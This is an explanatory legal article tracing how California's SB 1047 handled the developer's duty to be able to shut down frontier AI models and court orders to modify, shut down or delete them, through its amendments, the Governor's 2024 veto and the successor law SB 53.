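# Model shutdown and deletion in California's SB 1047: drafting, amendment, veto and successor laws

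## What SB 1047 was, and how a duty to be able to shut down differs from an order to do so

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required the companies that train such models to take precautions against mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, including being able to shut the models down. Early versions would also have let a court order a company to shut down or destroy its model. The Legislature passed the bill in August, in a version that no longer explicitly mentioned those orders, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

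Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill, with Senators Roth and Stern as coauthors. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means they promoted it and worked on it with its author. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April. The opponents were mostly business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association.

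### Models, harms and enforcement

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the final wording that both houses passed and sent to the Governor. It defined a *covered model* as an AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, as estimated by the developer at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's obligations for it. From 2027 a state agency could change both operation thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

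The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the version Wiener introduced in February, set no minimum training cost and also covered models of similar performance. Both versions targeted models that nobody was yet known to have built. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the computing threshold.

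Because a model in commercial use exists in many copies, the bill also defined *covered model derivatives*. These were copies of a covered model that were unmodified, changed in ways other than fine-tuning, fine-tuned too little to count as a new covered model, or combined with other software. In the enrolled text, the clause on fine-tuned copies covers only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less is not a derivative. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in June had no such cost condition, and the later wording looks like a drafting mistake.

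*Critical harm* was the bill's name for the disasters it sought to prevent. In the enrolled text it covered four kinds of harm, provided that a covered model or a derivative had caused the harm or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
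- losses on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime if a human did it (the crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from a larger software system if the covered model had not materially contributed to the system's ability to cause it.

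The Attorney General would have enforced these rules through civil lawsuits. Early versions of the bill also set up a Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, issued guidance and advised the Attorney General on possible violations, but it would have had no power to stop a model.

A suit of this kind can end in a civil penalty, *injunctive relief* or both. The enrolled text allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty would be at most $10 million. The penalty applied only where the violation had caused injury, death or loss of property, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Injunctive relief is a court order to do something or to stop doing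 it, which includes an order to shut down or delete a model.

### One duty and three kinds of order

The *shutdown duty* required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before beginning to train a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping a covered model, though the term's exact scope changed between versions of the bill. A company could meet the duty by installing controls that let its engineers halt a training run and cut off every server running the finished model, even if they never used the controls. If it began training without that capability, it would be in breach from the first day, even if its model never hurt anyone.

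The developer also had to state in its written safety protocol the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. It chose those conditions itself, but the bill required it to follow the protocol, and a breach could bring a lawsuit.

A *shutdown order* comes from a judge and applies to a particular model after a particular violation. Suppose the company releases its model without the safeguards that the bill required, and criminals use it to break into the control systems of several water utilities. The Attorney General sues, and the judge orders the company to take the model offline. The company keeps the model but may not run it until it has put the safeguards in place.

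In the same case, the judge might decide that no safeguard would hold and issue a *deletion order*, which commands the company to destroy the model, including the files needed to restart it. A judge who thought shutdown and deletion both went too far might instead issue an *order to modify* the model, which would leave it in service. The company might have to retrain it to refuse requests for working attack code, for instance, or cut off its access to tools that scan networks for weaknesses.

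A law can impose the duty without authorizing orders. It then makes sure that somebody can stop the model but leaves the decision to the developer. If a law authorizes orders without imposing the duty, a judge might order a shutdown that the company has no quick way to carry out. The duty therefore makes a shutdown order easier to obey. It helps much less with a deletion order, because being able to halt a model's servers does not help anyone find all the stored copies.

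The nickname "kill switch" has blurred the difference between a duty to be able to shut down a model and an order to do so. The Senate Judiciary Committee used it for the developer's capability and listed the court's remedies separately, much further down. The bill gave the developer control of the switch, but the nickname alone doesn't indicate who controls it, and a reader could easily assume the government does.

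### Why a stopped model can come back

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. To run the model, a computer loads the files where the weights are stored into memory and does the calculations. Stopping the model ends the calculations but leaves the files in place, so the company can load them later and run the same model again.

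If the company deletes every copy of the model's files, it can replace the model only by training again, which for a covered model would normally mean another nine-figure computing bill. The new model would be similar to the old one but not identical, because training usually starts from random numbers and is hard to repeat exactly.

Deletion is permanent only if it removes every copy of the weights. The developer could restore the model from a surviving backup, and a customer or thief who has the files can run it whatever the court has told the developer to do. Deletion, though the harshest of these orders for the developer, may therefore not protect the public from anyone else who holds the weights. A shutdown order has the same gap, since it does not stop the model from running on computers the developer does not control.

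The difference matters most when the judge is wrong. If a judge stops a model on weak evidence, the judge can lift the order when better evidence arrives, and the company has lost some weeks of revenue. Deletion is irreversible, and it also destroys the model that experts would need to examine to find out what went wrong. This is a strong reason to stop a model first and to consider deletion, if at all, only at the end of a case. Modification is reversible as long as the company keeps the earlier weights.

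A shutdown can be reversed, but if a hospital or an electricity grid relies on the model, the outage can do damage that restarting the model will not repair. The enrolled bill therefore required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

### Who could give the order

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could sue and ask for an order to shut down a model, but only a court could issue one. The bill is commonly misread as letting the Attorney General issue the order directly.

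The February version of the bill required the Attorney General to file a civil action on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. In that action, "the court may award" remedies including deletion and full shutdown. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as it stood on 16 April, made the suit optional by replacing "shall commence" with "may bring", but left the choice of remedy to the court.

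The Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the developer had broken the law and that the remedy fitted the case. The developer could have disputed both points, and the judge could have granted less than the Attorney General wanted, or nothing. In an emergency the Attorney General could have asked for a temporary restraining order, which courts can issue quickly, but a judge would have had to approve that too.

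An injunction is a court order, so only a judge could have granted one to the Attorney General. The enrolled text makes this slightly easy to miss. It let the Attorney General bring a civil action "to recover" a list of items that included injunctive relief alongside damages and attorney's fees, and the item for injunctive relief did not mention a court.

The Governor's emergency powers come from other California law. Early versions of SB 1047 would have required the Frontier Model Division to write guidance on which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency, and on what the Governor could order after proclaiming one. The bill did not add to the Governor's powers, and its text barred the guidance from limiting them.

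### The bill's path

The dates and votes below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill tracker's record of each action. The right-hand column marks the versions that changed the wording on shutdown or deletion.

| Date (2024) | Step | Shutdown or deletion wording |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | Original wording |
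| 20 March | Senate amendments | |
| 8 April | Senate amendments | |
| 16 April | Senate amendments | |
| 30 April | Senate amendments | |
| 16 May | Senate amendments | |
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 | |
| 5 June | Assembly amendments | Changed |
| 20 June | Assembly amendments | Changed |
| 3 July | Assembly amendments | Changed |
| 19 and 22 August | Assembly amendments, in two rounds | Changed |
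| 28 August | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16 | |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments, 30–9 | |
| 9 September | Enrolled text goes to the Governor | |
| 29 September | Governor Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The mark at 5 June covers everything since 16 April, when the bill still had Wiener's original definition of full shutdown. The new definition was in place by 5 June. The August amendments came after the bill had cleared its last Assembly committee. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes them to talks with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so this is a sponsor's account.

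## The duty to be able to shut a model down

The clause that imposed the shutdown duty hardly changed between February and August 2024, but the definition of *full shutdown* changed three times. That definition determined which copies of a model a developer had to be able to stop.

### Four versions of one definition

The California Legislature's February text defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". This included machines that someone else provided remotely by agreement, such as rented cloud servers. The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental organization, so on a literal reading the developer had to be able to stop its model on almost anybody's computer. On a milder reading, "a person" is whoever carries out the shutdown,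 and the developer need only reach its own machines. The milder reading is more plausible because nobody could comply with the literal one, but a company about to pay for a very large training run would not want to rely on it.

The California Legislature's text of 5 June replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model and anyone who operates a computing cluster (in practice, a large data centre). It also excluded models held under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately. In effect, this meant open-source licences, which offer everyone the same terms. The exclusion mattered mainly for copies on large rented clusters, because the new list of parties already left out machines owned by other people.

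Two weeks later, the Assembly privacy committee removed the list of machines and the licence clause. Its replacement defined a full shutdown as the cessation of operation of "any of the following": the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. The new definition dates from 20 June. FastDemocracy records an amendment on that day, just after the committee approved the bill, and the California Legislature's text of 3 July contains the committee's definition with no changes marked.

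The committee's version had two drafting problems. "Any of" could mean that a developer complied if it could stop just one of the three items, and the second item, "a covered model", was not limited to models under the developer's control. The California Legislature's text of 22 August fixed both, with "all of the following" and "a covered model controlled by a developer". The Legislature therefore added the final wording in its amendments of either 19 or 22 August, and it remained in the enrolled text.

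The enrolled text did not define "control". This hardly matters for a model on the developer's own servers, but it would matter if a developer licensed its weights to a cloud company that ran the model and sold access to it. The developer might have a contractual right to withdraw the model but no means of switching it off, and the bill left unclear whether that right amounted to control.

### What the developer had to do, and when

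The final definition listed training separately, so the shutdown capability that a developer needed before training began had to cover an unfinished training run as well as a finished model. The February definition was less clear about unfinished runs, because a partly trained model may not yet have used enough computing power to count as a covered model.

Early versions also exempted some developers from the duty. Under the California Legislature's February text, a developer that could reasonably exclude the possibility of dangerous capabilities could make a "positive safety determination" and then did not need the shutdown capability. By June this was called a "limited duty exemption". Under the 5 June text, a developer that claimed the exemption by an honest mistake stayed in compliance only if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until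 it met the ordinary requirements. This requirement to stop applied without court involvement.

The privacy committee removed the exemption, partly because it required developers to judge a model before the model existed. The duty therefore applied to every covered model, including those that their developers believed to be harmless, although it now reached fewer copies of each one.

Under the February text, developers had to describe in writing the conditions that "would require the execution of a full shutdown". Under the California Legislature's enrolled text, they had to describe the conditions under which they "would enact" one, which is a little softer. Neither text set a minimum, so a company could have met this requirement by writing that it would shut down only after a confirmed attack with mass casualties.

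Other parts of the enrolled bill gave companies some reason not to write lax shutdown conditions. A company would have to publish its safety protocol, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and give the Attorney General the full version on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each year whether the company complied. A court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care could also compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and an unusually lax shutdown condition would then count against the company.

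The obligation to consider critical infrastructure is absent from the 3 July text, so it too must have been added in August. It covered the risk from stopping "particular covered model derivatives" as well as the model. Suppose an electricity company depends on one adapted copy that the developer hosts. The developer would have to consider the effect of stopping that copy, and might warn the company or give it a few hours to switch to something else. It is less clear that the developer could leave the copy running, because a full shutdown by definition stopped all the derivatives it controlled.

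### The cluster operator's separate duty

Developers often train and run their models on someone else's machines, and the bill placed a separate duty on the operators of those machines. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines joined by very fast connections that could be used to train AI and could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster that just met this threshold would take about twelve days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model a covered model. The operator's duty applied when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model.

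From February until at least 5 June, the bill required the operator to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". It did not define an emergency or specify who would declare one. The privacy committee's rewrite dropped the phrase, and the enrolled text required operators to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

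The new wording turned a duty about models into a duty about hardware, which is easier for a cloud company to meet because it can cut off a customer's machines without knowing what is running on them. The new duty was also broader than the old one. Once a customer was large enough to trigger it, the operator had to be able to stop machines running any of that customer's models, including small ones and ones that somebody else had trained.

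The bill gave the operator much more freedom than the developer over when to use this capability. The operator did not have to write down when it would cut off a customer, and it was not subject to the infrastructure clause. It also faced lower penalties of at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

### Three copies of one model

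Suppose a company trains a covered model and has no exemption. It runs one copy in its own data centre and a second on a large cluster rented from a cloud company. It then publishes the weights under an open-source licence, and a stranger downloads a third copy and runs it at home. The table shows who had to be able to shut down each copy.

| Copy | February text | 5 June text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
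| In the developer's data centre | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| On rented cloud machines | Developer, and the cloud company in an emergency | Developer, and the cloud company in an emergency | Developer and the cloud company |
| On the stranger's computer | Developer, if "a person" means anyone | Nobody | Nobody |

Little changes for the first two copies. The developer can shut down its own servers, which run the first copy, and can end its program on the servers it rents from a cloud company, which run the second. If the developer failed to act, the cloud company could cut the power to the second copy but not to the first.

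People fought over the third copy, and the result changes if the stranger rents a large cluster instead of using a home computer. The licence exclusion in the 5 June text would have kept that copy outside the definition, so the cloud company would have had no duty to be able to stop it. The enrolled text had no such exclusion, so if the stranger rented enough computing to train a covered model, the cloud company would have had to be able to shut the machines down, whatever the model's licence. The final text narrowed the developer's duty but extended the cluster operator's duty to some uses of open models that the June text had excluded.

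### The open-source objection and the replies

Open-source developers publish weights so that others can run and alter the model without asking permission. A critic quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) objected that the developer loses control of a model once a third party has downloaded it, and that the bill gave no answer as to how a shutdown could then work. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of the same thing in a letter that the privacy committee quoted. It found the June licence exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and inadequate anyway. (The letter, as the committee reproduced it, misquotes the exclusion, which rather supports the first complaint.)

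The objection also has a commercial version. A startup may choose an open model because no supplier can take it away. If the developer of every such model could shut it down, the startup's product would depend on a decision the developer could make suddenly, and the startup might well build on something else. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, warned lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), which follows media law.

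Wiener replied that the requirements focused on "well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models", according to *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. This is a good answer to startups that fear having to build their own shutdown systems, but it doesn't help those that fear losing a model made by one of these larger developers. The June amendments did more than this argument to address that second fear.

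The privacy committee responded to this worry by writing that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". It added that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, without changing the model itself. This is also the only practical method, because if a developer shipped the weights with a program that checked for a stop signal, a competent user could delete the program and keep the weights.

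### Did the narrower definition answer it?

Nobody had to be able to shut down a copy that a startup had downloaded and was running on its own machines. The critic in THE Journal described a bill that covered models of "similar performance" and required a shutdown to stop all derivatives. That criticism was about two months out of date when the article appeared on 19 August, because the Legislature had dropped the performance test on 5 June and limited the derivatives on 20 June. The committee's assurance went slightly further than its own drafting, which did not limit "a covered model" to one the developer controlled until August. The gap was small, because an unmodified copy held by someone else counted as a derivative, and the limit already applied to derivatives.

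Startups that use a model on the developer's servers or rent a very large computing cluster would still have been exposed to a shutdown, but they already depended on a supplier that could cut them off. The bill might even have helped those using the developer's servers, since the developer would have had to publish at least a redacted account of when it would shut the model down.

After the shutdown definition was fixed, the Chamber's complaint about responsibility for distant users still had force against a different part of the bill. The enrolled text prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and this rule took account of derivatives that the developer did not control. A company that publishes weights cannot withdraw them if it later finds a danger, which makes it harder to argue that the risk of release is reasonable. How far the rule would have discouraged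 open release depends on what a court would have counted as unreasonable.

The narrower definition made the shutdown duty less effective for safety. The duty covered copies the developer controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded, from which users could remove the safeguards. If researchers discovered a month after an open release that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could shut down its own copies but would have no duty, or means, to shut down the rest. The developer also did not have to be able to shut down a stolen copy, though the bill required it to secure the model against theft and to report a theft to the Attorney General within 72 hours of discovering it.

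The February text would not have enabled developers to shut down copies on other people's computers. Taken literally, it would have made open release unlawful for any covered model without a positive safety determination, because a developer that published the weights could no longer shut down every copy. This would have provided real protection, but it would also have come close to banning the largest open models, an effect not stated openly in the bill. The enrolled text relied instead on the developer's judgment of risk before release. For copies outside the developer's control, the only shutdown capability it required was the cluster operator's switch.

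## Court orders to modify, shut down or delete a model

Section 22606 of the bill set out what the Attorney General could ask a court for after a developer broke the rules. The February version listed deletion and shutdown of a model, and the July version added modification. In August the Legislature removed all three, but the remaining wording was so general that a court might still have been able to order them.

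### February: deletion in one paragraph, shutdown in the next

The February text of SB 1047 gave the court three kinds of remedy. The first was "preventive relief", meaning an injunction, restraining order or similar order against anyone who broke the rules, including an order to delete the model and its weights. The second was other relief that the court thought appropriate, such as damages for people who had suffered a loss or an order for the full shutdown of a covered model. The third was a civil penalty.

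A court could grant preventive relief only in response to harm or to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This condition applied to relief under "this paragraph", and the shutdown order was in the next paragraph, so on a literal reading the condition did not cover it.

The literal reading has odd results. Suppose a developer never writes the safety protocol that the bill requires, and nobody is hurt. A judge could not order the developer to write one under the first paragraph, because that would be an injunction, but could shut the whole model down under the second. Probably no one intended this. A developer's lawyer would have argued that a shutdown order is an injunction wherever the bill mentions it, and that the condition on injunctions therefore applied.

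The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed with the lawyer in June. It listed deletion, damages and shutdown, then wrote that "these remedies are only available in response to harm" or an imminent risk. This support is weaker than it appears, because in the same summary the committee described the civil penalty in terms that the Legislature had already replaced, so it was probably working from an older version. It also applied the condition to damages, which no reading of the paragraphs supports.

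### What changed by June

The remedies were unchanged in the California Legislature's text of 8 April, which still required the Attorney General to sue. By 5 June, the section had changed considerably and the suit was optional.

The California Legislature's June text replaced "harm" with a list: death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, and theft of property. An imminent risk or threat to public safety still counted. The list ruled out vaguer injuries, such as damage to a company's reputation, but set no minimum severity. A court could therefore have ordered the deletion of a model that wrecked one small firm's computers, even though the damage would be far below the $500 million in the bill's definition of critical harm.

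The June text also limited what courts could order for early violations. For violations before 1 January 2026, a court could not order deletion or impose a civil penalty, and it could order a full shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat to public safety. For violations before 1 July 2025, it also could not award damages to the people affected. The Legislature added these limits after 8 April.

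The grace period doesn't settle how to read the two paragraphs, because it fits both readings. If a court needed an imminent threat to order a shutdown before 2026, it presumably needed something less afterwards. That could be no harm at all, under the literal reading, or past harm alone, under the committee's. A developer could not have known which reading a court would adopt.

In February the maximum civil penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. From 5 June it was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a company that spent $100 million on computing and $50 million on data and equipment, the maximum fell from $15 million to $10 million. Neither version required harm before a court could impose the penalty, except during the grace period in the June text.

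### July: three orders in one list

Wiener had promised the privacy committee that he would work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to restructure the enforcement rules. The judiciary committee approved the bill 9 to 1 on 2 July, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, and the Assembly amended the text the next day.

According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the new version let a court award injunctive or declaratory relief, "including, but not limited to", orders to modify the covered model, carry out a full shutdown or delete the model. (Declaratory relief is a court's formal ruling on what the law requires, without an order to do anything.) The new version put shutdown and deletion in the same list, which removed the main reason for treating them differently.

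The July list sensibly added modification, a milder order than shutdown or deletion. A judge who saw only shutdown and deletion named in the bill might have thought of those first. The earlier versions also allowed milder measures, since they permitted any injunction, but only if the harm condition was met.

It is less certain whether the July list kept that condition. Foley & Lardner did not mention one, but the firm summarized the whole enforcement section in a sentence or two and could easily have left out a qualification. The Legislature had kept a harm condition on injunctions since February, and dropping it in the same amendment that named three drastic orders would have been a large change.

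### August: the names go, and the harm condition moves

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with further amendments on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3. This last round of changes removed the named orders. The enrolled text let the Attorney General seek remedies including "injunctive or declaratory relief" and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", but it did not mention modification, shutdown or deletion among them.

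The enrolled text now attached the harm condition to the civil penalty, which also applied only to violations in 2026 or later. It put no such condition on injunctions. Since June, the Legislature had made it harder to fine a developer before anyone was hurt and, at least on paper, easier to get an injunction.

The grace period for shutdown and deletion orders was also removed. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction from the start of 2025, a year before the first penalties could have applied.

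*Guide to SB 1047*, by the commentator Zvi, similarly reads the late text as making fines depend on harm but letting the Attorney General seek an injunction when a developer fails to take reasonable care. The enrolled text went a little further, allowing an action for any violation of the chapter, including failing to publish a required document or file a statement of compliance.

Some of the pressure for the August changes came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a July 2024 letter, it offered to support the bill if the Legislature amended it. One of its main requests was to limit what it called pre-harm enforcement by the state to cases where a company failed to write, publish or follow a safety protocol, where it made materially false statements about the protocol, or where there was an imminent and catastrophic risk. Otherwise, Anthropic preferred to rely on liability after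 harm occurred. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to prescribe the right precautions, and that the threat of lawsuits would push companies to find them.

That argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents, where a court can make the developer pay for the damage. It is much weaker for the disasters SB 1047 addressed. No company could compensate the victims of a biological attack with mass casualties, and a company that expects such an attack to bankrupt it has less reason to spend money preventing the worst cases.

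Wiener said the amendments accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, but not all. His office said the enforcement change narrowed pre-harm enforcement without eliminating it, which is accurate for penalties. Anthropic got less than it had asked for on injunctions, because the enrolled text allowed them for violations well outside Anthropic's short list. The Legislature limited civil penalties more than Anthropic had proposed. A developer that ignored its protocol without hurting anyone would have fallen within Anthropic's list, but under the enrolled text it would have faced a civil penalty only if the violation posed an imminent risk.

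Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

### Could a court still have ordered a shutdown?

A court could probably order a company to shut down a model that was dangerous enough, even if no statute mentioned shutdown. Injunctions ordinarily require a defendant to stop doing something, and a statute does not usually have to name the particular thing.

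A court could also have taken a model offline by enforcing the bill's ban on using or releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so the developer might have been able to keep running the model in its own laboratory. To stop the training of a new model, the Attorney General would have had to rely on the duties that applied before training began, such as having a safety protocol and the ability to carry out a full shutdown.

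The shutdown duty slightly strengthens this argument, because a developer that had complied with it could hardly claim in court that a shutdown was technically impossible. The act also instructed courts to interpret it liberally and preserved remedies under other laws, including California's Unfair Competition Law, which already lets the Attorney General seek injunctions against unlawful business practices.

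The bill's drafting history supports the opposite reading. When a legislature removes a provision from a bill before passing it, California courts often take this as evidence that the final law should not have that provision's effect. A developer would have argued that the Legislature must have meant something by naming full shutdown in the July text and removing it by August.

A weakness in this argument is that the July list only gave examples of injunctive relief and expressly did not limit the court to them, so removing them does not obviously shrink the court's general power. If legislators had wanted to forbid shutdown orders, they could have written that, as they had done in June for violations before 2026. They may have removed the examples because they alarmed people or seemed unnecessary. The change is some evidence against a power to order shutdown, but I would not expect it to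 override the general wording in a case of real danger.

Courts commonly ask whether an injunction is needed to prevent irreparable injury, meaning harm that money cannot put right. If the Attorney General had to prove this every time, courts would rarely have granted an injunction before any harm occurred. But the test is easier to meet when a government sues under a law that specifically provides for injunctions, as SB 1047 did.

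In the leading California case, *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a waste-disposal company from breaching local land-use restrictions. The state Supreme Court held that if the government shows a reasonable probability of winning, the judge presumes that the public would suffer more without a preliminary injunction than the defendant would under one. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then compare the actual harm to each side.

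Under this rule, the Attorney General could fairly easily have obtained an order to write a missing safety protocol, because writing one does a company no grave harm. But a developer facing the shutdown of its main product could probably have rebutted the presumption, and the Attorney General would then have needed evidence that the model was dangerous. Although the enrolled text had dropped the harm condition for injunctions, a judge weighing a shutdown would in practice have required much of the same proof.

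### Could a court still have ordered deletion?

An order to delete a model is more doubtful. An injunction should go no further than necessary, and a judge who can order a company to stop running a model and secure its weights will rarely need to order the weights destroyed. Deletion might be justified if the company had already defied a shutdown order or could not protect the weights from theft.

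Supporters of a deletion power could point to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which has required deletion in several settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models built with its users' photos, after alleging that the company misled those users. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a similar term in 2023 after its facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

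These cases show that regulators regard deletion as a usable remedy and that companies can carry it out. They are less helpful on whether a judge could impose it under SB 1047, because the companies agreed to the terms and no court had to approve deletion over their objections. Everalbum and WW International also gave up models made from data they should not have had or used. Under SB 1047, the training data might have been lawful, and the reason for deletion would have been the model's danger. Rite Aid is the closest comparison, since its system harmed people when the company used it, but losing that system was a far smaller loss than losing a model that cost $100 million to train.

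An appeal would also have delayed deletion of the weights. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order that requires a defendant to take new action, such as destroying files, but not an order that only forbids an action.

### One skipped protocol under four texts

Suppose that in 2026 a developer trains and releases a covered model without writing a safety protocol, and no exemption applies. At first nobody is hurt. Later, investigators find that a criminal group is using the model to prepare an attack on a city's water supply, and that the developer has no safeguards that would stop it. The table shows which orders a court could have made at each stage.

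| Text | Nobody hurt and no imminent threat | Imminent threat |
|---|---|---|
| February | No deletion; shutdown only on the literal reading | Shutdown or deletion |
| 5 June | No deletion; shutdown only on the literal reading | Shutdown or deletion |
| 3 July | Depends on whether the harm condition still applied | Modification, shutdown or deletion |
| Enrolled | Order to write the protocol; shutdown possible but unlikely to last once the developer complied | Shutdown likely; deletion only if nothing milder would work |

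The February and June texts also allowed a civil penalty at both stages, while the enrolled text allowed one only at the second. If the developer had broken the rules in 2025 instead, the June text would have allowed shutdown only at the second stage, and neither deletion nor a civil penalty at either stage.

The August amendments made the least difference when the danger was greatest, since a judge would probably have stopped the model under any of the four versions if an attack was being prepared. They weakened the state's powers at the first stage, because a developer that skipped its protocol could not be fined. If the Attorney General noticed in time, the developer could only be ordered to write one and perhaps to pay legal costs. This gave developers little incentive to write the protocol before anyone asked for it.

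### Guidance for an AI emergency

A shutdown order might also have come from outside the courts, during an emergency. The February text required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on emergency orders but did not list the orders to cover, so the guidance might or might not have included stopping a model. The division also had to appoint a committee to advise the Governor on when to proclaim an emergency.

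Both provisions were still in the bill on 5 June, and Foley & Lardner described similar ones in the July version. The enrolled text omits them, along with the Frontier Model Division. Without the guidance, a Governor would have had to work out during such an emergency whether the office's existing powers extended to shutting down a private company's model.

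## The veto and the laws that followed

The bill that reached Governor Newsom in September 2024 still contained the shutdown duty, and its general wording would probably still have let a court order a shutdown. He mentioned neither the duty nor court-ordered shutdowns when he explained his veto.

### The reasons in the veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this might give people a "false sense of security" about how well the state controlled AI, because a cheaper model built for one narrow purpose might be just as dangerous, or more so. He also thought the bill might hold back useful innovation.

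Next he objected that the bill held large systems to strict standards for even their most basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

Newsom's last objection was about evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He still agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

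Newsom did not mention shutdown, deletion or injunctions in his veto message. He referred only to "certain safeguards and policies" and wrote that there must be severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, which if anything favors strong remedies. The shutdown duty was public knowledge, since the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described it near the top. But his silence does not prove that he accepted the duty, because a California governor has to sign or veto a bill like this as a whole and need not list every objection.

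### Wiener's reply and other explanations

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener summarized the Governor's criticism of the bill as "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and complained that the Governor's office had not raised these points while the bill could still be amended. He wrote that the veto left AI companies with unenforceable voluntary commitments and no binding restrictions from US policymakers. He did not specifically defend the shutdown duty.

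The contradiction is less clear than Wiener made it sound. Someone who thinks regulation should depend on risk instead of size can consistently want to regulate a dangerous small model but not a harmless use of a large one. The veto message is harder to reconcile with Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later. That law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, excludes small models and applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used. Perhaps Newsom minded a crude threshold less when the law using it required less.

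Others offered explanations that were not in the veto message. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the technology industry's influence. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that officials who could not judge the industry's warnings may have thought a veto safer. Lobbyists on both sides had pressed the Governor's office, as had members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities. Olle's and Kousser's explanations are plausible, but they are guesses about motive.

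### SB 53: a duty to publish and to keep promises

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The AGORA archive of AI laws includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

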